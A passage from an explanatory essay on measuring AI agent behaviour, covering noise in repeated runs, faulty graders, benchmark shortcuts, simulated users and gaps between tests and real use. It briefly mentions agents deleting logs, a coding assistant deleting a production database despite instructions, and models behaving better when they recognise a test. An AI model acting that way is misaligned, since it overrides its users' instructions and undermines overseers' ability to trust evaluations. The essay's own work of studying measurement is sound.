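Comparing option scores with live deletion rates assumes the live rates are correct, but they can be wrong too. The rates would change somewhat if the researcher reran the agents, the grading software might miscount deletions, and a test server differs from a customer's.

### How noise limits agreement

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation across models that reflects real differences and not chance. It also equals the correlation we would expect between two independent repeats of the measurement. Unreliable measurements can't correlate strongly with anything:

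observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the live rate)

If the two reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, a scored prompt that tracks the true deletion rates perfectly will still show a correlation of only about 0.67.

Measured rates can easily have a reliability of only 0.5. Suppose models delete the logs in 20% of runs on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 15 runs per model, chance adds as much variation to the measured rates as the real differences do, so the reliability is 0.5. Raising it to 0.9 takes 135 runs per model. If the average rate is 1% and the standard deviation is half a percentage point, even a reliability of 0.5 takes nearly 400 runs per model. The scored prompt isn't perfectly reliable either, because another wording or option order would give somewhat different scores.

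A researcher who knows both reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of their product. With the values above, an observed correlation of 0.5 suggests a true one of about 0.75. With few models, this estimate is rough and can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If a model behaves unusually well in both measurements because it recognizes them as tests, the correlation can be too high.

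This kind of noise weakens correlations but doesn't shift average rates, so it can't explain why Jaipersaud and Creager's two-letter prompt overestimated harmful actions by a factor of 13.

### How much repeated runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this noise with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran all 500 tasks ten times for each combination. The success rates of the best and worst of the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

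Whether 1.5 points matters depends on how much the models differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a single pass over the benchmark has a reliability of about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 2 points, as it might be for versions of one model, the reliability is 0.64, and even a perfect proxy would correlate at only 0.8 with the single-pass scores. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

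Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, as Gonuguntla's control forks also showed. It can also change the behavior being measured. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example at temperature zero, two runs on a bug in the Django web framework produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens, then one wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

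An agent's total score can stay the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of business software tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked first in all three rounds. It passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 30 outcomes changed between those rounds. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran the same web-development agent twice at temperature zero, and 11.5% of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

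This matters most for someone who scores a prompt about a single task and checks it against a single run. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. Differences between questions accounted for 30% of the variation in GPT-4o's outcomes on the hardest questions and 77% of the variation in GPT-5's on the easiest, with the rest due to chance. Even a perfect estimate of each question's success probability would therefore have a correlation of only 0.55 with GPT-4o's single-run outcomes on the hardest questions. Averaging five runs per question would raise the correlation to 0.83.

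Mustahsan and colleagues show that spending a fixed budget on more tasks, rather than on more runs of each task, gives a better estimate of an agent's average success. A researcher who wants to know how an agent handles one particular dilemma can't add tasks and so needs repeated runs.

More capable agents aren't necessarily more repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA and τ-bench. It scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order, so a test of which action comes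 next may disagree with a live run even when the overall behavior is similar.

### When the grader ignores the decision

Repeating the runs doesn't correct errors in how a test grades them. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found another fault in MedAgentBench, a medical-records test. When an agent tries to change a record, the software replies that the request was "executed successfully" but changes nothing, and the grader uses that message as evidence.

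*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines a case closer to propensity. The multi-turn part of BFCL, the function-calling test, has 800 conversations in four categories of 200. In two categories, one turn lacks a value or function the model needs. For example, the user asks to buy shares without saying which company. Under the benchmark's definition, the model should ask for the missing information.

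The official scorer compares the model's calls with a reference solution, turn by turn. The reference has no calls for the incomplete turn, so the scorer skips that turn and does not penalize a model for guessing a company there. The user's messages are a fixed script, which supplies the missing information on the next turn whether or not the model asked for it. If the model then asks for confirmation instead of acting, it gets no answer and fails the whole conversation.

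BFCL also contains a complete version of each of these conversations. Liu and Han used 223 matched pairs in which the missing information was necessary for an action that changes something, such as placing an order. For each version they recorded one bit, whether the model attempted such an action on that turn:

decision accuracy = ½ × [P(attempt | complete) + P(no attempt | incomplete)]

A model that always acts scores 50%, and so does one that never acts.

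| Model | Official score | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
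| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 ranks first on the decision of when to ask and sixth on the official score. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.1, so a scored prompt that perfectly predicted when models ask would look worthless if a researcher checked it against the official score. The order near the top of the decision ranking is uncertain because most models are within a few points of each other. GPT-5.4 came first in 78% of resamples.

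Decision accuracy and the official score also moved differently when the instructions changed. With one added line telling it to act directly and not to ask, GPT-5.4 attempted an action on 22.8% of the turns with a missing value, up from 11.4%. Its decision accuracy barely changed, because it also acted more often when the request was complete, but its official score rose by 13.5 and 16.0 points in the two categories with missing information. The opposite instruction improved Gemma 4 31B's decision accuracy by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories.

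The official gain had some meaning, because the official score measures whether a model carries on to the end, which decision accuracy ignores. In about 55% of the runs that went from failure to success, GPT-5.4 had previously asked for information, received it and then stopped too early. But a developer who used the official score to check whether an instruction made an agent guess less would get the wrong answer. For that question, one decision from a situation the agent reached is a better standard than the success of the whole run.

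### From WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web

Early tests of web agents were too easy, though this wasn't clear from the scores. By early 2025, developers were reporting close to 90% success on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites and people judging the results. The best of six agents, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61% of the tasks. Most of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

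Shortcuts explain part of the difference. Xue and colleagues built an agent that could only search Google and open one of the results. It solved 51% of sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of sampled Online-Mind2Web tasks. A scored prompt about navigating a website could have failed to predict success on WebVoyager because many of the tasks required little navigation. WebVoyager's automatic judge also agreed poorly with people.

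The best agents have since nearly solved Online-Mind2Web. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* gives the leading score as 97.7% in August 2026, based on human judgments. The second-best agent on the list in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* has 97.3%, about one task fewer. The top scores are now too close together for the benchmark to show whether a proxy ranks the best agents correctly.

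Further down, it is hard to tell what the scores measure. Careerflow, which companies pay to judge their agents' runs, lists one agent built on GPT-5.4 at 57.3%. Browser Use, a company that sells a competing agent, lists OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 as 93%, with no published judge or scaffold. The two figures might differ because of the scaffold, the judge or both. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for the benchmark, *Online Mind2Web*, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of tasks in one scaffold and 32.0% in the other. The leaderboard's team ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, and has stopped adding models so that it can study reliability.

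Scores on newer tests are lower still. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop workflows, the top score in Yutori's list was 20.6% in July 2026. The new tasks may be harder, so a low score on them isn't evidence that the old benchmark was wrong. The search-only agent is better evidence, because it revealed a specific way to succeed on WebVoyager without the skill the test was supposed to measure.

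### Simulated customers

Many live tests also need a person for the agent to talk to, and developers usually have another language model play that part. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. With most general-purpose simulators, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time.

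The simulators were easier to deal with than real people. They gave more details at the start, were more polite and complained less when something went wrong. 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions.

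People also disagreed with the automatic grader. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people judged 71% successful. Of those it marked as passes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can also be wrong, since a customer may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. A proxy can't agree with both people and the grader when their judgments differ this much.

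In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the simulated customer moved a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. People from four countries also tried 18 tasks with the agent, three at each of six difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with 39% of US participants on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated conversations, and with 31% on tasks it had never completed in simulation.

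The second result may be partly due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues set the difficulty levels using only five simulated runs per task, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Success rates also differed by dialect, at 50.6% for US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English, so no single rate applies to all of an agent's users.

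In the original disk-space example, the agent deletes the logs in 75% of runs, including 10.5% in which it asks the user and gets permission. These figures assume that users agree half the time. If a simulated user agreed 90% of the time, the deletion rate would rise to about 83%, even though the agent's own choices and the option score for asking would stay the same.

### From test success to ordinary use

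Agents can also succeed in a test because its designers have made the relevant information easy to find. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gave agents the same eight tasks in a simulated company that existed before anyone wrote the tasks and in an environment built around each task. Agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria in the company and 76.7% in the task-specific environments (95% interval for the difference, 1.0 to 15.6 points). In the company, they failed 175 times because they never reached the necessary evidence, compared with 63 times in the task-specific environments. A scored prompt that supplies all the evidence leaves agents nothing to find, so it could agree well with the easier live test and poorly with the harder one.

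Work that passes every available check can still fail under new conditions. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents long engineering problems and lets them test their work on visible cases before it is graded on hidden ones. The three strongest models scored both ways averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. One in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. Ranking models by their visible scores would also have moved Gemini 4 Argon from eighth place to fifth. But on five tasks whose visible cases resembled the hidden ones, the visible scores were at most 3.1 points higher. This suggests live tests can be a good standard when their conditions match those of later use.

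*AlphaEval* (2026) takes 94 tasks from companies' actual requirements. The highest score was 64.4 out of 100, by Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and the same model scored 53.5 in Codex. The paper describes the low top score as a gap between research and production, but these tasks could also be harder than those in other benchmarks. Showing a gap would require measuring the same agents both on the test and in ordinary use.

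Few studies check predictions against real use. OpenAI did so with its forecasts of how often new models would misbehave after release, but those mostly concern single replies in chat. Rabanser and colleagues cite incidents from real use, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Such incidents show that an agent can misbehave this way, but not how often it does.

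### Finding out which measurement is wrong

Suppose a scored prompt suggests that model A deletes logs more often than model B, but in 30 live runs of each model, A deletes them in 20% and B in 30%. The standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so the live ranking could easily reverse in another 30 runs. The researcher should repeat the live runs, rescore the prompt with other wordings and option orders, and investigate further only if the disagreement remains.

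The next step is to read the runs and check the server itself. The live result needs correcting if the grader counted a deletion that the agent announced but didn't make, or missed deletions because the agent used an unusual command. A researcher can also run the test on an agent that does nothing, or on one that always asks. If either scores well, the test isn't measuring what its name suggests.

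If the grading is correct, the researcher can save the prompts from moments when the agents could have deleted the logs, and compare three numbers for each model: the option score on the original prompt, the option score on the saved prompts, and how often sampled responses to the saved prompts delete the logs. If the two option scores differ, the original prompt probably describes the wrong situation. If they agree but the sampled deletion rate differs, the likely cause is the menu or the missing reasoning. If all three agree, the scores are accurate for that decision, and the live rates differ because of how often each agent reaches it or what happens afterward.

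None of these comparisons shows whether the live test resembles real use. To find out, the researcher can replace the simulated user with people in a sample of runs, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, or put the task on a copy of a real server with its usual clutter. If the live ranking changes to match the scored prompt's, the original live test was probably wrong, and if it stays the same, the prompt is more likely to be wrong. Records from deployed agents would be even better evidence, if the company has them.

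The researcher should apply the same checks to some cases where the prompt and the live test agree. Almost any live test has faults, and someone who looks for them only after a disagreement will tend to find reasons to believe the prompt.
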